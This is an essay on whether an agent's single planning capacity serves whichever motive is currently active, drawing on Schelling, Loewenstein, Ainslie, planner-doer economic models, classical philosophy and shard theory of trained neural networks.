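# Whether an agent's planning ability serves whichever motive is currently active

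## The question and the terms it needs

People and animals usually have several motives at once, and these often conflict. A person can want both a cigarette and healthy lungs, but probably does not have a separate ability to think ahead for each want. Economists who study self-control, psychologists who study craving and researchers who study the goals of trained neural networks have all had to take some view of how one capacity for planning relates to many motives. A common view is that far-sighted motives have the advantage, because someone who cares about the distant future can foresee temptation and arrange to avoid it. The objection is that a person who is craving something can use the same planning ability to get it.

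*The intimate contest for self-command*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), describes a smoker who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal in disgust, swears that he is finished with them, and three hours later is out looking for a shop that is still open. Suppose the corner shop shut at ten, so he works out that the petrol station must still be open. He takes cash because his wife reads the card statements, and he offers to walk the dog. The plan has several steps, relies on correct predictions about opening hours and his wife, and gets him the cigarette. Whose foresight was that? He used foresight to protect his health when he destroyed the cigarettes, and he seems to have used it again on the trip to the petrol station, which did nothing for his health.

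Schelling likewise wrote that the "flesh" often seems to have "as ingenious an intelligence" as the spirit in getting round the spirit's precautions. He based this on familiar behaviour rather than an experiment.

### Planners, motives and horizons

A *planner* is whatever part of an agent predicts the consequences of possible action sequences and selects among them. Someone uses one to work out which bus will get them to the station in time for a train. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026), define planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. That definition doesn't specify where the value comes from. The same reasoning about buses and trains would work for a traveller going to a hospital appointment or to a casino.

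A *motive* is anything that makes some outcomes count for more in the agent's choices, such as hunger, a craving, or a wish to stay healthy. Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) gives two cases that separate motive from planning. A hotel guest who knows he will want to watch the late film makes sure his room has a television. Another guest knows the same about himself and, for that reason, asks for a room without one. Both make the same forecast, and their planning is about equally hard, but they book opposite rooms. Only the second guest has a conflict in Schelling's sense, since he now wants to frustrate a preference he expects to have later. The first is providing for a change of mood, as people do when they shop for dinner straight after breakfast.

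A motive's *horizon* is how far into the future outcomes still count under that motive. A *short-horizon motive*, such as the urge to scratch an itch, gives weight only to outcomes that come soon after a choice. A *far-sighted motive*, such as the wish for a comfortable old age, gives weight to outcomes that come long after it.

A motive's horizon is different from the number of steps in a plan. Schelling considered the idea that the backsliding smoker discounts the future very steeply, and remarked that for some behaviour the rate would have to be 100 percent per hour or even per minute. At 100 percent per hour, a cigarette twenty minutes away keeps about four fifths of its value, so a walk to the petrol station with half a dozen steps in it can easily be worthwhile. At 100 percent per minute, the same cigarette keeps about a millionth of its value, and the walk is not worthwhile. A short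 horizon therefore rules out long projects, but it can still leave room for clever planning over twenty minutes.

Planning is demanding because K options at each of N decisions give K<sup>N</sup> possible sequences. Four options at each of ten decisions give more than a million. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that people cope by dropping unpromising branches and looking fewer steps ahead. People also fall back on *habit*, which means repeating what brought reward before in similar situations. *Model-based control*, by contrast, means choosing by working out consequences from a learned model of the world. A driver who takes her usual road home without thinking is acting from habit. If the road is closed and she pictures the map to find a way round that she has never driven, her control is model-based. Model-based control is slower than habit, but it can find a good action in a situation the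 agent has never met, where habit has no past experience to draw on.

### Hot and cold states

A *visceral state* is a bodily or emotional condition, such as hunger, pain, craving or arousal, that feels good or bad in itself (usually bad) and changes the relative desirability of different goods and actions. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) gave the idea its standard form in the study of decisions. The paper also separates visceral states from tastes. A liking for barbecued chicken is a taste and stays fairly stable over months, while hunger comes and goes with deprivation and the smell of the grill, and leaves no lasting change in what the person is disposed to want.

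A person in the grip of a visceral state is in a *hot state*, and a person free of it is in a *cold state*. Schelling's memory of trying to toughen himself for Antarctic exploration as a boy shows the difference. He resolved to sleep with one blanket too few. Each evening he removed the blanket while he was warm, then woke up freezing in the night, cursed himself and vowed to put it back the next day. By the next bedtime he was warm again. He was in a hot state when he was freezing, but he always made the decision at bedtime, in a cold state. Loewenstein's general claim is that people give too little weight to visceral states they are not currently feeling, whether those are their own past or future states or someone else's. Misjudging, in one state, what one will want or do in the other is usually called the *hot-cold empathy gap*.

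According to Loewenstein, how a hot state affects planning depends on its intensity. At low intensity, people respond sensibly. A slightly sleepy person, for example, skips an evening out. At moderate intensity, people show the familiar failures of self-control and use tricks to try to prevent them. At the highest intensity, the state can leave people unable to decide at all. Many drivers fall asleep, for example, though "no one decides to fall asleep at the wheel," as he put it.

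Attention also narrows more selectively than the phrase "living in the moment" suggests. Loewenstein expected a hungry person to be short-sighted when choosing between food now and food later, but to choose between money now and money later much as anyone else would, provided the money could not buy food. If he is right, a craving makes a person short-sighted mainly about things that could satisfy it.

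### Why far-sighted motives should have the advantage

The argument for the far-sighted side starts from timing. Someone who wants to be healthy in twenty years has a reason to think this morning about tonight's party, while someone who cares only about the pleasure of the next few minutes does not. A person can therefore act on the far-sighted motive first, often through a *commitment device*, a step taken now that removes or penalizes an option that may tempt them later. Examples include putting the alarm clock across the room and opening a Christmas savings account, where Schelling describes depositors accepting less interest in return for protection against themselves.

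Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, built this asymmetry into a model. They treated a person as an organization with one planner and a series of "doers", one for each period of life. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about that period. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend everything. The planner cares about the whole life and can restrain the doers by imposing rules, such as a ban on borrowing, or by changing what they enjoy, for instance by attaching guilt to overspending. Shefrin (2025) counts the version published in 1981 as the first formal two-system model of individual choice in economics. The model is relevant to the quitting smoker because only the planner devises strategies. The doers have desires and immediate control, but they never look for a way round a rule. This follows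 from how Shefrin and Thaler set up the model, so it is not evidence that cravings are unable to plan.

*Shard theory* applies a similar expectation to trained neural networks. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory, which treats values as learned influences on decisions, called *shards*. Past reward builds up each shard, and particular contexts activate it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile and finds it rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to meet the friend, and over time a friendship shard forms. The overview *Shard Theory* presents the theory as a research programme on reinforcement learners in general, meaning any system that reward shapes, with predictions for both artificial networks and humans. LawrenceC's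 critical summary of the theory describes shards as making "bids" to a planner. A shard for juice might bring a memory of juice to mind, because this has led to plans for getting juice in the past. By default, the shards do no planning or search of their own.

A trip to the supermarket illustrates the far-sighted advantage in these terms. A shopper has a shard for sweets, which the sight of sweets activates, and a shard for health, which is active at home while she writes her list. She predicts that she will buy sweets if she walks down the sweets aisle, so she plans a route that avoids it. The sweets shard never becomes active, so it has no chance to influence the plan. Some writers on the theory expect this advantage to accumulate until the shards that make most use of planning control the agent.

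The shopper's success depends on the sweets shard being inactive while she plans. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, pointed out that such arrangements are vulnerable because the wayward self needs only occasional control to spoil the "straight" self's plans, even if the "straight" self is in command most of the time. Suppose the shopper has skipped lunch, and a poster in the window activates the sweets shard before she gets inside. The dispute is over whether her planning now helps her get the sweets.

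### Three accounts of planning under a strong drive

On the *ownership* account, only far-sighted motives can use the planner. On the *capture* account, the planner keeps working and serves whichever motive is currently active. On the *suppression* account, a strong drive weakens planning and acts through habit or impulse. Their predictions differ when the drive is strong and its goal is several steps away.

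| Account | Pursuit of the drive's object | Planning for other goals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No plan; the person takes only what is within reach | Intact |
| Capture | A competent plan, including unfamiliar steps | Still possible, though the person may neglect it |
| Suppression | A clumsy or habitual attempt | Weakened as well |

Ownership predicts that the smoker, with his cigarettes gone, will crave one but stay at home. Suppression predicts that he will pat the pocket where he used to keep the packet, or walk to the corner shop and find it closed. Only capture predicts that he will go to the petrol station with the cash and the dog.

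The last column of the table helps tell ownership from suppression. Both predict that the craving smoker will make no good plan for getting a cigarette. But if ownership is right, he should still be able to plan tomorrow's meeting or how to avoid the shop well, while if suppression is right, he should be worse at those too.

Capture can be true even if the craving usually loses. A smoker's planning ability could serve his craving for ten minutes a day and his health for the rest, and the motive to protect his health might prevail overall. Different accounts could also hold at different strengths of drive. Loewenstein's gradient would fit capture at moderate intensity and suppression at the extreme.

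### Why a changed choice is not enough

Much of the everyday evidence about temptation is that people choose differently when a drive is strong. Shefrin and Thaler describe a diner who always orders too much because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen, but who would have ordered the right amount by telephone at three in the afternoon. They also imagine a man who prefers fish for dinner at three o'clock but prefers meat at dinner time. In both cases the wants have shifted, with no detectable change in the planner, because ordering steak takes no more foresight than ordering fish. All three accounts allow for this change in wants.

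A case can show that a drive has redirected a person's planning, and not just changed what they want, only if the object is out of reach and getting it takes steps that aren't already routine for them. It also helps to know that the person made the plan after the drive began, since people can make a plan in a cold state and carry it out in a hot one.

Real cases are often ambiguous on these points. Loewenstein repeats the story of Charlie T, a former heroin user who, after a long time without the drug, felt an irresistible craving and rushed out of his house to find some. Charlie felt as if an external force were driving him, which sounds like suppression. Finding heroin after a long break takes money and a seller, which sounds more like capture. But he may just have gone back to an old address, and the story doesn't give enough detail to tell.

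A brain-surgery patient in the same paper is a clearer example of behaviour without a plan. She said she was not hungry, but when she saw other patients at lunch, she pushed them aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. Minutes earlier she had said yes to a piece of chocolate, but when none appeared she did not pursue it. She is only one patient, and her brain was injured, so her case is weak evidence about ordinary cravings.

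Laboratory tasks can control the steps, but researchers still have to infer planning. The most influential test is the *two-step task*. A first choice usually leads to one pair of options and occasionally to another, and a second choice from that pair is then rewarded or not. When a rare transition leads to a win, someone acting from habit tends to repeat the first choice, whereas someone using a model of the task sees that the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the winning option. The original experiment found a mixture of the two patterns. Kuperwajs and colleagues report later work showing that sophisticated habit learning can imitate planning on this task, and that people who plan from a wrong idea of its structure can look habitual. A lower planning score during a craving could therefore mean that the craving has weakened the person's ability to plan, or that the person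 is planning properly from a mistaken idea of the task.

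## The argument that planning serves the active motive, and the replies

The shopper who has skipped lunch and seen the poster still knows the supermarket's layout and can still work out a route through it. The argument that her planning will now help her get the sweets has four premises.

1. A person has one capacity for planning, which all of her motives share.
2. This capacity takes its goals from whichever motives are active at the time.
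3. Context, such as hunger or the sight of a poster, decides which motives are active.
4. Neither a short horizon nor a strong drive makes the capacity work less well.

If all four premises are true, then while a short-horizon motive is active, a person plans as well for it as she would for any other. The conclusion is only about how well she plans, so she may still leave without any sweets. She might think of a good way to get them and then decide that she cares more about her teeth.

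The capture account needs all four premises. Defenders of the ownership account have to say that a craving can be active without giving the planner a goal. Defenders of the suppression account can agree that the planner would serve the craving, but will say that a strong enough craving stops the planner from working properly.

No single author seems to make the argument in this form, so this is a reconstruction. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of artificial general intelligence who also writes about how the brain produces motivation, comes closest in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024). He holds that any thought a person finds attractive tends to set off a search for ways to make it come true. In his example, someone in bed has a train to catch. The thought of being up and on the way attracts them, so they plan to move one foot at a time, with a caffe mocha at the station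 as a reward, but the feel of the pillow also attracts them, which sets off a search for reasons why five more minutes would probably be fine. "Awkwardly, this is symmetric!" Byrnes writes, though he then argues that the symmetry is only partial.

The premise that an agent has just one planner is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that it values all its competing options on a single scale. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2005), in *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, cites the neuroscientists Shizgal and Conover, who argued that orderly choice needs some circuitry to do this. They may well be right, but the options could still come from either one planner or several.

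### Reason in the service of appetite

Philosophers have long described reasoning that serves appetite. In the *Republic*, Plato tells of a young man whose father has lost his property in the courts. Afraid of poverty, the son turns to making money and sets his love of it on a throne in his soul, like a Persian king. Reason must sit on the ground beside the throne and may only work out how to turn a little money into more (553c–d).

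This is a clear case of planning for an unworthy goal, but love of money isn't much like a craving. It lasts for years and makes the man suppress his other appetites because they are expensive. Plato's "democratic" man is more like the shopper, since he drinks one day and diets on water the next, following whichever desire he has at the time (561c–d), though Plato doesn't tell us how well he plans for either. Earlier in the book, Plato makes the general claim that reason keeps its power whichever way it is turned. People who are wicked but clever see very sharply, he says, and the sharper their sight, the more harm they do (518e–519a).

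In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle comes closer to the argument about temptation. His *incontinent* person knows what would be best but gives in to appetite anyway. Such a person, he says, can correctly work out how to get what he is after, and so end up doing himself great harm (VI.9). Aristotle calls the ability to find the means to any target, good or bad, *cleverness*. It deserves praise when the target is noble and is mere cunning when the target is bad, and practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good target (VI.12).

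Elsewhere Aristotle writes as if passion does interfere with thought. He compares the incontinent person to someone asleep, mad or drunk, who can recite the verses of Empedocles without any real grasp of what they mean (VII.3). He distinguishes people who deliberate but fail to stick to their decision from impetuous people, who never deliberate (VII.7). He also thinks that drives differ, because an angry man acts openly while a man moved by appetite schemes (VII.6). If he is right about this, capture could better explain lust or greed, and suppression could better explain rage.

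David Hume gave the idea its most famous wording in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions" (2.3.3). He argued that people use reasoning to learn what is true and what causes what, but that neither kind of knowledge moves anyone who doesn't already want something. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer because he wants to know what he must pay, and the total would not move him to act if he didn't care about the debt.

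Hume also explains why the far-sighted side of a conflict looks like reason. Some passions, such as the love of life or kindness to children, disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reasoning. He takes strength of mind to be the victory of these calm passions over violent ones. On this view, the shopper is no more rational when she thinks of her health than when she thinks of the sweets, and in both cases reason only finds the means. This supports the premise that the planner takes its goals from motives. It gives much less support to the premise that a strong drive leaves the planner unharmed, since Hume could be right about where goals come from even if violent passions made people reason badly about means.

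### One planner and many shards

Shard theory offers some support for both ownership and capture. Pope and Turner say that the shards capable of planning will manage the agent's future contexts to keep the sweets shard inactive. This suggests ownership, because the sweets shard is only something to plan around. But they also deny that shards are small agents, each with its own world model. If that is so, the health shard relies on a model of the supermarket that belongs to the whole agent. The sweets shard is part of the same agent and could use that model too, which suggests capture.

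LawrenceC's summary of the theory is compatible with capture for a similar reason. Its juice shard has only a learned habit of prompting the planner. If nothing had ever drawn the planner's attention to a juice pouch, the shard would be no more likely to prompt the planner about one than to do anything else at random. Once prompted, the planner can come up with a way of getting juice that nobody has tried. So a craving that cannot plan at all, in this sense, might still cause a good deal of planning.

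Turner makes this explicit with the example of a candy shard, which he describes as a large collection of small rules. He spells out three of them. One makes the person grab candy that is in the centre of their vision. Another makes them salivate if they hear the word "candy" while they are at least slightly hungry. The third tells a "planning API" to make obtaining candy a subgoal when hunger is above 50, blood sugar is low, and the plan under consideration suggests that candy is obtainable. An API, or application programming interface, is a standard way for one program to call on another, and many different shards could call on the same planner. The shard is a sketch with an invented hunger figure, so it isn't evidence about anyone's brain, but it shows what a leading proponent thinks the theory allows.

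The sketch also suggests that the three accounts could each be partly true of one motive. The grabbing rule would work even if the planner were switched off, while the planning rule depends on the planner for the whole solution. Whether a hungry man reaches for food or drives to the shop may then depend mostly on whether there is food in front of him.

Motives might share a planner because learning favours simple solutions, which pushes heuristics to reuse each other's machinery for deliberation. This was suggested in an exchange between Turner and Thane Ruthenis, who has also written about how shards might turn into values. It would be wasteful for five heuristics to have five slightly different ways of computing whether the agent can reach the other side of the room. The argument is reasonable, but it works best for general skills such as finding a route. A heuristic that handles the same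 narrow problem every day could do well enough with its own machinery.

Ruthenis instead thinks the planner's job is to satisfy the weighted sum of all the shards' preferences, including those the present situation does not evoke. On this view, the hungry shopper's planner still takes her health into account when the poster is in front of her. How much this helps depends on the weights. If hunger raises the weight on sweets, and nothing nearby reminds her of her health, the planner may still choose much the same trip down the aisle. If the weights hardly change between contexts, the premise that active motives set the goal is false, and the argument for capture fails.

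Turner expects some conflicts between contexts to disappear once an agent notices them. He imagines an AI trained by researchers to collect diamonds, with a shard for looking at diamonds that becomes active when some are nearby. The AI goes to look at the nearby diamonds and misses a brief chance to obtain 100 more elsewhere. Obtaining the 100 first and looking at the nearby diamonds afterwards would have been better by the standards of both shards. An agent that understood this would have a reason to change itself to avoid the mistake, and every shard involved could support the change. This works because the two aims conflict only over timing. A smoker who wants a cigarette tonight and also wants never to smoke again can't satisfy both desires by changing the order.

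### The cigarette in the bag

In *The Active Self*, an earlier post in the same series, Byrnes describes a person trying to give up smoking. He thinks of a cigarette, and there is one at the bottom of his father's bag. He realizes he could empty the bag, take the cigarette and put everything back, and he does. He made this plan after the urge began, it has three steps in the right order, and reflex could not have produced it. Byrnes doesn't say why the person repacks the bag, but presumably it is to keep his father from noticing. If so, the plan also allows for something that could happen after he finishes the cigarette.

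People who smoke while trying to quit often say they did it "without thinking". Byrnes finds this odd, since their plan drew on experience of the world and could hardly have come about by chance. He prefers "unreflectively", and distinguishes the thought of smoking from the thought of oneself smoking. The would-be quitter finds the thought of smoking attractive, so he starts looking for ways to do it. He would find the thought of himself smoking unpleasant, but the episode is over so quickly that this thought never comes up.

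Byrnes argues that the symmetry fails for the most powerful plans, because they take account of how the planner's own mind works, and making them involves thinking about oneself. Suppose the quitter's wish to smoke conflicts with his promise to stop. He reasons that the smell of smoke and the cigarettes within reach at his friend Jo's house would help him overcome the promise, so he should drive there. To think of this plan, he has to picture himself as someone who is trying to defeat his own promise, and he dislikes that picture. The plan starts to look bad, and he may well stop thinking about cigarettes altogether. The person who wants to get out of bed has no such problem, because he likes the thought of himself getting up. He can make deals with himself, or hold the thought of being up so firmly in mind that the pillow doesn't draw his attention. Byrnes thinks this last move is what people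 call willpower.

This view is a compromise between capture and ownership. Both unendorsed urges and endorsed goals can use the planner for quick, simple plans that mostly involve moving one's body, but only endorsed goals can use it for plans that direct attention.

Byrnes doesn't claim the advantage is decisive. He suggests that people innately dislike controlling their attention, and that the dislike grows with the effort. Someone who holds the thought of getting up too loosely will drift back to the pillow, but holding it too tightly will be so unpleasant that he gives up. The dislike also varies with mood. The innate dislike is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says he knows of no experiment that has looked for the brain signal it requires.

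The bigger difficulty with using this to defend far-sighted motives is that endorsement and far-sightedness are different things. A man who is happy to be a smoker likes the thought of himself with a cigarette. He can make elaborate plans to get one, including plans about his own mind, even if he cares about nothing later than this evening. Another man has held a grudge against his brother for ten years and is ashamed of it. His motive is far-sighted, but on Byrnes's account he should find it hard to plan his revenge for long, because he dislikes seeing himself as vengeful.

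People can also come to endorse a temptation while they are being tempted. Byrnes mentions a tired person who has had enough of being their "best self" and goes to bed. This person doesn't see going to bed as acting on an alien urge. Similarly, the sleeper who looks for reasons to stay in bed may find one that convinces him. Byrnes counts that search as a way of controlling attention, but in a later example he rules out such strategies for anyone who wants to stay in bed. The two passages may be consistent if looking for an excuse takes very little self-reflection and finding a good one makes staying in bed acceptable on reflection. After that, nothing in the account would prevent more ambitious planning.

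The example of the smoker on his way to the petrol station is also awkward for Byrnes. The smoker could hardly think of paying in cash without picturing what his wife would say to him. If thinking of oneself as a smoker reliably ended plans to smoke, he should have turned back then. Some people do smoke in secret, so the thought doesn't always have this effect. Armchair examples can't establish how often it does.

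### Near goals and long plans

Another defence of the far-sighted side is that short-horizon motives don't have much use for planning. But a plan with a short horizon can still have many steps, as the trip to the petrol station showed. Suppose someone wants to see a band that is playing tonight and never again, and the tickets have sold out. He finds a man who is selling one, agrees a price, borrows the money, collects it, swaps his shift, finds a babysitter, looks up the last train, gets across town, meets the seller and joins the queue. His plan has ten steps, yet he may not care about anything that happens after midnight. Joining a pension scheme, by contrast, can take one signature, although the money won't arrive for forty years.

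A motive that sounds childish can also influence long-term plans. Ruthenis imagines a shard for lollipops that favours a well-paid career, because the person's model of the future predicts that a good salary would buy a lot of lollipops. Such a shard would stop being short-sighted once it responded to predicted lollipops as well as visible ones.

A better version of the defence appeals to practice. Distant goals tend to need longer plans than near ones, so someone who thinks a lot about her future gets more practice at planning for it and may become better at it. But if she has only one planning ability, practice improves it for every purpose, and years of organizing her finances will also make her rather good at hiding a gambling habit from her bank.

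Practice could still improve each motive's own ability to prompt the planner. If shards learn their bids from past rewards, as in LawrenceC's summary, a bid should be easier to learn when the reward comes soon. A smoker who thinks of the petrol station gets his reward within twenty minutes, whereas someone who thinks of going for a run may wait years for the benefit to her heart. Cravings could therefore become very good at prompting the planner. This is only an inference from the theory, and it ignores the praise or pride that can reward a run on the same day, but it does not support the idea that practice favours distant goals.

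### Being active more often

Far-sighted motives may also be active in a greater variety of situations. A wish to be healthy is relevant to breakfast, the journey to work, a holiday and a party, whereas Turner's candy shard engages the planner only when the person is hungry and candy seems available. Turner says that a value is more likely to remain a large part of someone's life if more situations activate it. By the same reasoning, it would also be more likely to keep a large share of the planner's time.

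This seems true of some far-sighted motives and false of others. Many people think about their pensions for an hour a year, while a heavy smoker may want a cigarette every hour. A motive's breadth depends on the person's history and surroundings, and far-sighted motives aren't necessarily broad. Even a motive that controls the planner for most of the day can be absent for the ten minutes that matter. Schelling made this point when he argued that the wayward self needs only occasional control.

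The argument is stronger if both motives are active during those ten minutes. Premise 2 refers to "whichever motives are active", which allows for several. A smoker who still feels some concern for his lungs might buy a single cigarette from a stranger when he could have bought a packet. Byrnes thinks people can plan for two contradictory goals by switching between them, so a person might spend half a minute on how to get up and the next half minute on why there is no hurry. In both cases, some of the planning serves the craving, but not all of it. This still counts as capture, though the smoker's behaviour will look less single-minded than the simple version of the argument suggests.

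### Acting before the drive does

The main advantage claimed for far-sighted motives is timing, and the argument for capture leaves this largely intact. If the planner serves whichever motive is active, then in the morning it serves the wish to be healthy, and the craving has no influence until it becomes active. A commenter on LawrenceC's summary gives the example of cocaine. The commenter doesn't want any and knows that taking it would lead to addiction, so has avoided it for a lifetime and never developed a craving.

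An agent can plan to avoid triggering a motive only if it can predict when that motive will become active, and Turner explains why it would learn to. Imagine someone who wants pretzels only when he is near a bag of them. He plans to walk past the bag and out of the house. If he doesn't know how pretzels affect him, he will wrongly predict that he leaves without eating any. An agent that learns by predicting what happens next will correct such errors, and so learn when each of its motives becomes active. It can then plan to leave by the back door to avoid the pretzels.

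Another of Turner's examples shows the limits. A man is kind and considerate except in one particular holiday home, where he becomes angry and abuses his wife. If he knows this about himself and makes his plans somewhere else, he will keep away from the house and try to get rid of the motive. But he may already be in the house, or he may have misjudged its effect on him, and the hot-cold empathy gap gives some reason to expect such misjudgements. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, adds that people find it hard to keep avoiding temptation for long periods. A recovering alcoholic can take a different road home to avoid the pub, but he will eventually be invited to a wedding or another event where people are drinking.

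Knowledge of one's own motives is also useful to both sides. The man standing next to the pretzels can predict that he won't want them once he has left the house. If he simply wants pretzels now, that prediction gives him a reason to hurry, and perhaps even to send away the friend who is about to remind him of his diet.

The two motives do differ in what they give a person reason to do. Only a far-sighted motive gives him a reason to restrict what he can do tomorrow. Someone who cares only about the next half hour has no reason to sabotage tomorrow's visit to the doctor, since the pretzels will be long gone by then. But he does have a reason to get round any obstacle between him and the pretzels in that half hour, including his own good intentions. Most of his long-range planning therefore serves the far-sighted motive, and this would be true even if he planned equally well for both. This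 can make the ownership account look right. A friend who saw only the commitment devices, and never the trip to the petrol station, would conclude that he never planned to satisfy his cravings.

### Drives that last long enough to bargain

All of this treats a temptation as something brief. Ainslie's work suggests that many temptations last long enough for a person to make plans on their behalf. He thinks that people and other animals discount delayed rewards along a *hyperbolic* curve, in which a reward loses value roughly in proportion to the wait for it. Ainslie writes the present value of a reward as

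*V* = *V*<sub>0</sub> / (1 + *kD*),

where *V*<sub>0</sub> is what the reward would be worth immediately, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose that a woman's *k* is 1 per hour, that a bottle of wine at seven in the evening is worth 50 to her, and that sound sleep at midnight is worth 100. At nine in the morning the wine is ten hours away and worth about 4.5, while the sleep is fifteen hours away and worth 6.25, so she intends to stay sober. At six in the evening the wine is worth 25 and the sleep only about 14. The two values are equal at three in the afternoon, when each is worth 10.

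So she prefers the wine from three until seven. Four hours is enough time to buy a bottle, cancel an early meeting and find an occasion to celebrate. If she discounted both rewards exponentially at the same constant rate, the ratio between their values would never change, so her preference wouldn't either. In the *Précis*, Ainslie says that temporary preferences like this can last from minutes to days, and that the conflicting processes can in effect bargain with each other.

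The bargaining works through the person's predictions about herself. If the woman believes that drinking tonight means she will drink every night, her choice tonight puts a lot of future sleep at stake, and that may be enough to keep her sober. A thought experiment by the psychologist John Monterosso shows that resisting makes sense to a person only while she thinks today's choice is evidence of what she will choose later. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow onwards, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse the cigarette in front of her. She would still have very little reason to refuse it if the angel had instead told her that she would never smoke again after today, whatever she did now.

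A person who wants to give in therefore needs a reason why today doesn't count. Ainslie describes people trying out such reasons ("today is special"), checking whether they find them credible and revising the ones that fail, often very fast. This has the structure of a plan, since the person proposes something, predicts how it will affect her future behaviour and changes it if the prediction is bad. Byrnes thought unendorsed urges could rarely use this kind of self-reflective planning. But the excuse also has to leave the woman confident that she will stay sober in future, so she might accept a birthday as a reason to drink but not an ordinary Tuesday. Both the wish to drink and the wish to stop therefore shape the excuse, which means Ainslie's description isn't a pure case of capture.

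A lapse can do disproportionate harm when the excuse for it turns out to be bad. Dieters and recovering alcoholics, for example, sometimes lose control completely after a single slip. In Ainslie's view, a slip does its damage by changing what people expect of themselves. He cites research in which alcoholic volunteers drank either an alcoholic punch or a placebo that they couldn't tell apart from it. Believing they had drunk alcohol made the volunteers crave it, but the alcohol itself did not. This fits his view better than the explanation that the first drink sets off a physical appetite for more. He concludes that the physical causes of addiction work through motivation and never bypass it, so his account differs greatly from suppression.

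Many experiments support his claim that preferences reverse as rewards get closer, but he concedes that self-prediction is very difficult to study in a laboratory and that brain imaging had added little by the time he wrote. Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, object that hyperbolic models attribute people's failures to an inherently irrational way of trading the present against the future. They propose a model of *bounded rationality*, in which people choose sensibly within the limits of what they can work out, and which takes into account the complexity of the options they face. If something like that is behind most lapses, the woman with the wine may have no temporary preference for her planning to serve, and may just be finding it hard to work out what a long series of evenings will add up to.

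A drive that keeps returning also makes it less clear which motives have short horizons. A drinker might, while drunk, hide a bottle behind the books for the next day. He may be afraid of waking up with nothing to drink in the house, and hiding the bottle relieves that fear immediately. Or his wish to drink may extend to tomorrow's drinking, in which case it isn't a short-horizon motive, and he has used his planning to make it harder to stay sober when he wakes up wanting to.

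## Formal models of one planner with several motives

A person who acts in the morning can block a craving that starts in the evening. Calculating how much that head start is worth requires specifying what each motive values, how far ahead it counts consequences, and how difficult restraint and escape are. Economists have built models that do this since the 1970s, mostly to explain saving and addiction rather than to find out whether a craving can plan. To build them, they had to decide which parts of a person could look ahead, and much of what the models predict follows from that decision.

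### The planner and the doers

In Shefrin and Thaler's model, a person has a total of *Y* to spend over *T* periods. The doer for period *t* chooses that period's consumption, *c*<sub>t</sub>, and gets satisfaction *Z*<sub>t</sub>(*c*<sub>t</sub>) from it. More consumption always brings more satisfaction, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. The planner consumes nothing and has the utility function

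*V*(*Z*<sub>1</sub>, *Z*<sub>2</sub>, …, *Z*<sub>T</sub>),

which depends on how satisfied all the doers are.

Let *θ*<sub>t</sub> be the guilt that the planner attaches to spending in period *t*. Guilt lowers the doer's satisfaction and the gain from each further unit of spending, so the doer voluntarily stops at *c*\*<sub>t</sub>(*θ*<sub>t</sub>). The planner chooses the levels of guilt that maximize *V*, given how each doer will respond and that total spending cannot exceed *Y*.

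Suppose there are two periods, each with its own doer, and 100 to spend. A doer who spends *c* gets satisfaction √*c* − *θc*, where *θ* is the guilt per unit spent, and the planner adds the two satisfactions together. With no restraint, the first doer spends everything and the total is 10. Using guilt alone, the planner does best by setting *θ* at about 0.11 in the first period. The first doer then stops at 20, the second spends 80, and the total is about 11.2. A rule that gives each doer 50 raises the total to about 14.1, because it avoids guilt, which cancels half the pleasure of whatever the first doer spends.

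People can get round almost any rule, with some difficulty. Shefrin and Thaler point out that buying an annuity doesn't help someone who can still borrow freely. But the doer in their model never seeks out a lender who doesn't know about the annuity. The model assumes that the doer is short-sighted, and with that it assumes that the planner owns the planning ability, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) notes in its background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize. *Unfinished business* (2020), a later paper on the planner–doer framework, lists temptation among the things the 1981 version did not yet model.

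Shefrin and Thaler's analogy fits capture better than their equations do. They compare the person to a bank whose owner hires an employee to approve loans. The employee judges loans as well as the owner does but doesn't keep the profits, so the owner limits his discretion, perhaps by not letting him approve very large loans. The employee could use his skill to get around such a rule, for instance by splitting one large loan into two smaller ones. The doers in the equations have the employee's bad incentives but lack his skill.

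### Restraint at a price

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) replaced the planner with a patient *long-run self* and the doers with a series of *short-run selves*. Both kinds of self get the same utility, *u*, from the current period. The short-run self ignores everything after that, while the long-run self maximizes *u*<sub>1</sub> + *δu*<sub>2</sub> + *δ*<sup>2</sup>*u*<sub>3</sub> + …, where the discount factor *δ* lies between 0 and 1. In each period, the long-run self first decides how much self-control to exert, which changes what the short-run self will enjoy. The short-run self then takes whichever action it now likes best.

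Self-control is unpleasant. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of getting the short-run self to take action *a* is proportional to the pleasure it gives up:

*C*(*a*) = *γ*[*u*(best) − *u*(*a*)].

Here *u*(best) is the utility of the most tempting action available now, and *γ* measures how difficult self-control is. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game between the selves has the same outcome as a single decision-maker maximizing the discounted sum of *u* − *C*.

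They apply this to saving. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, the person saves a constant share of her wealth in each period, equal to

*δ* / (1 + *γ*(1 − *δ*)).

When *δ* is 0.9, she saves 90 percent if self-control is free, about 82 percent if *γ* is 1, and 60 percent if *γ* is 5.

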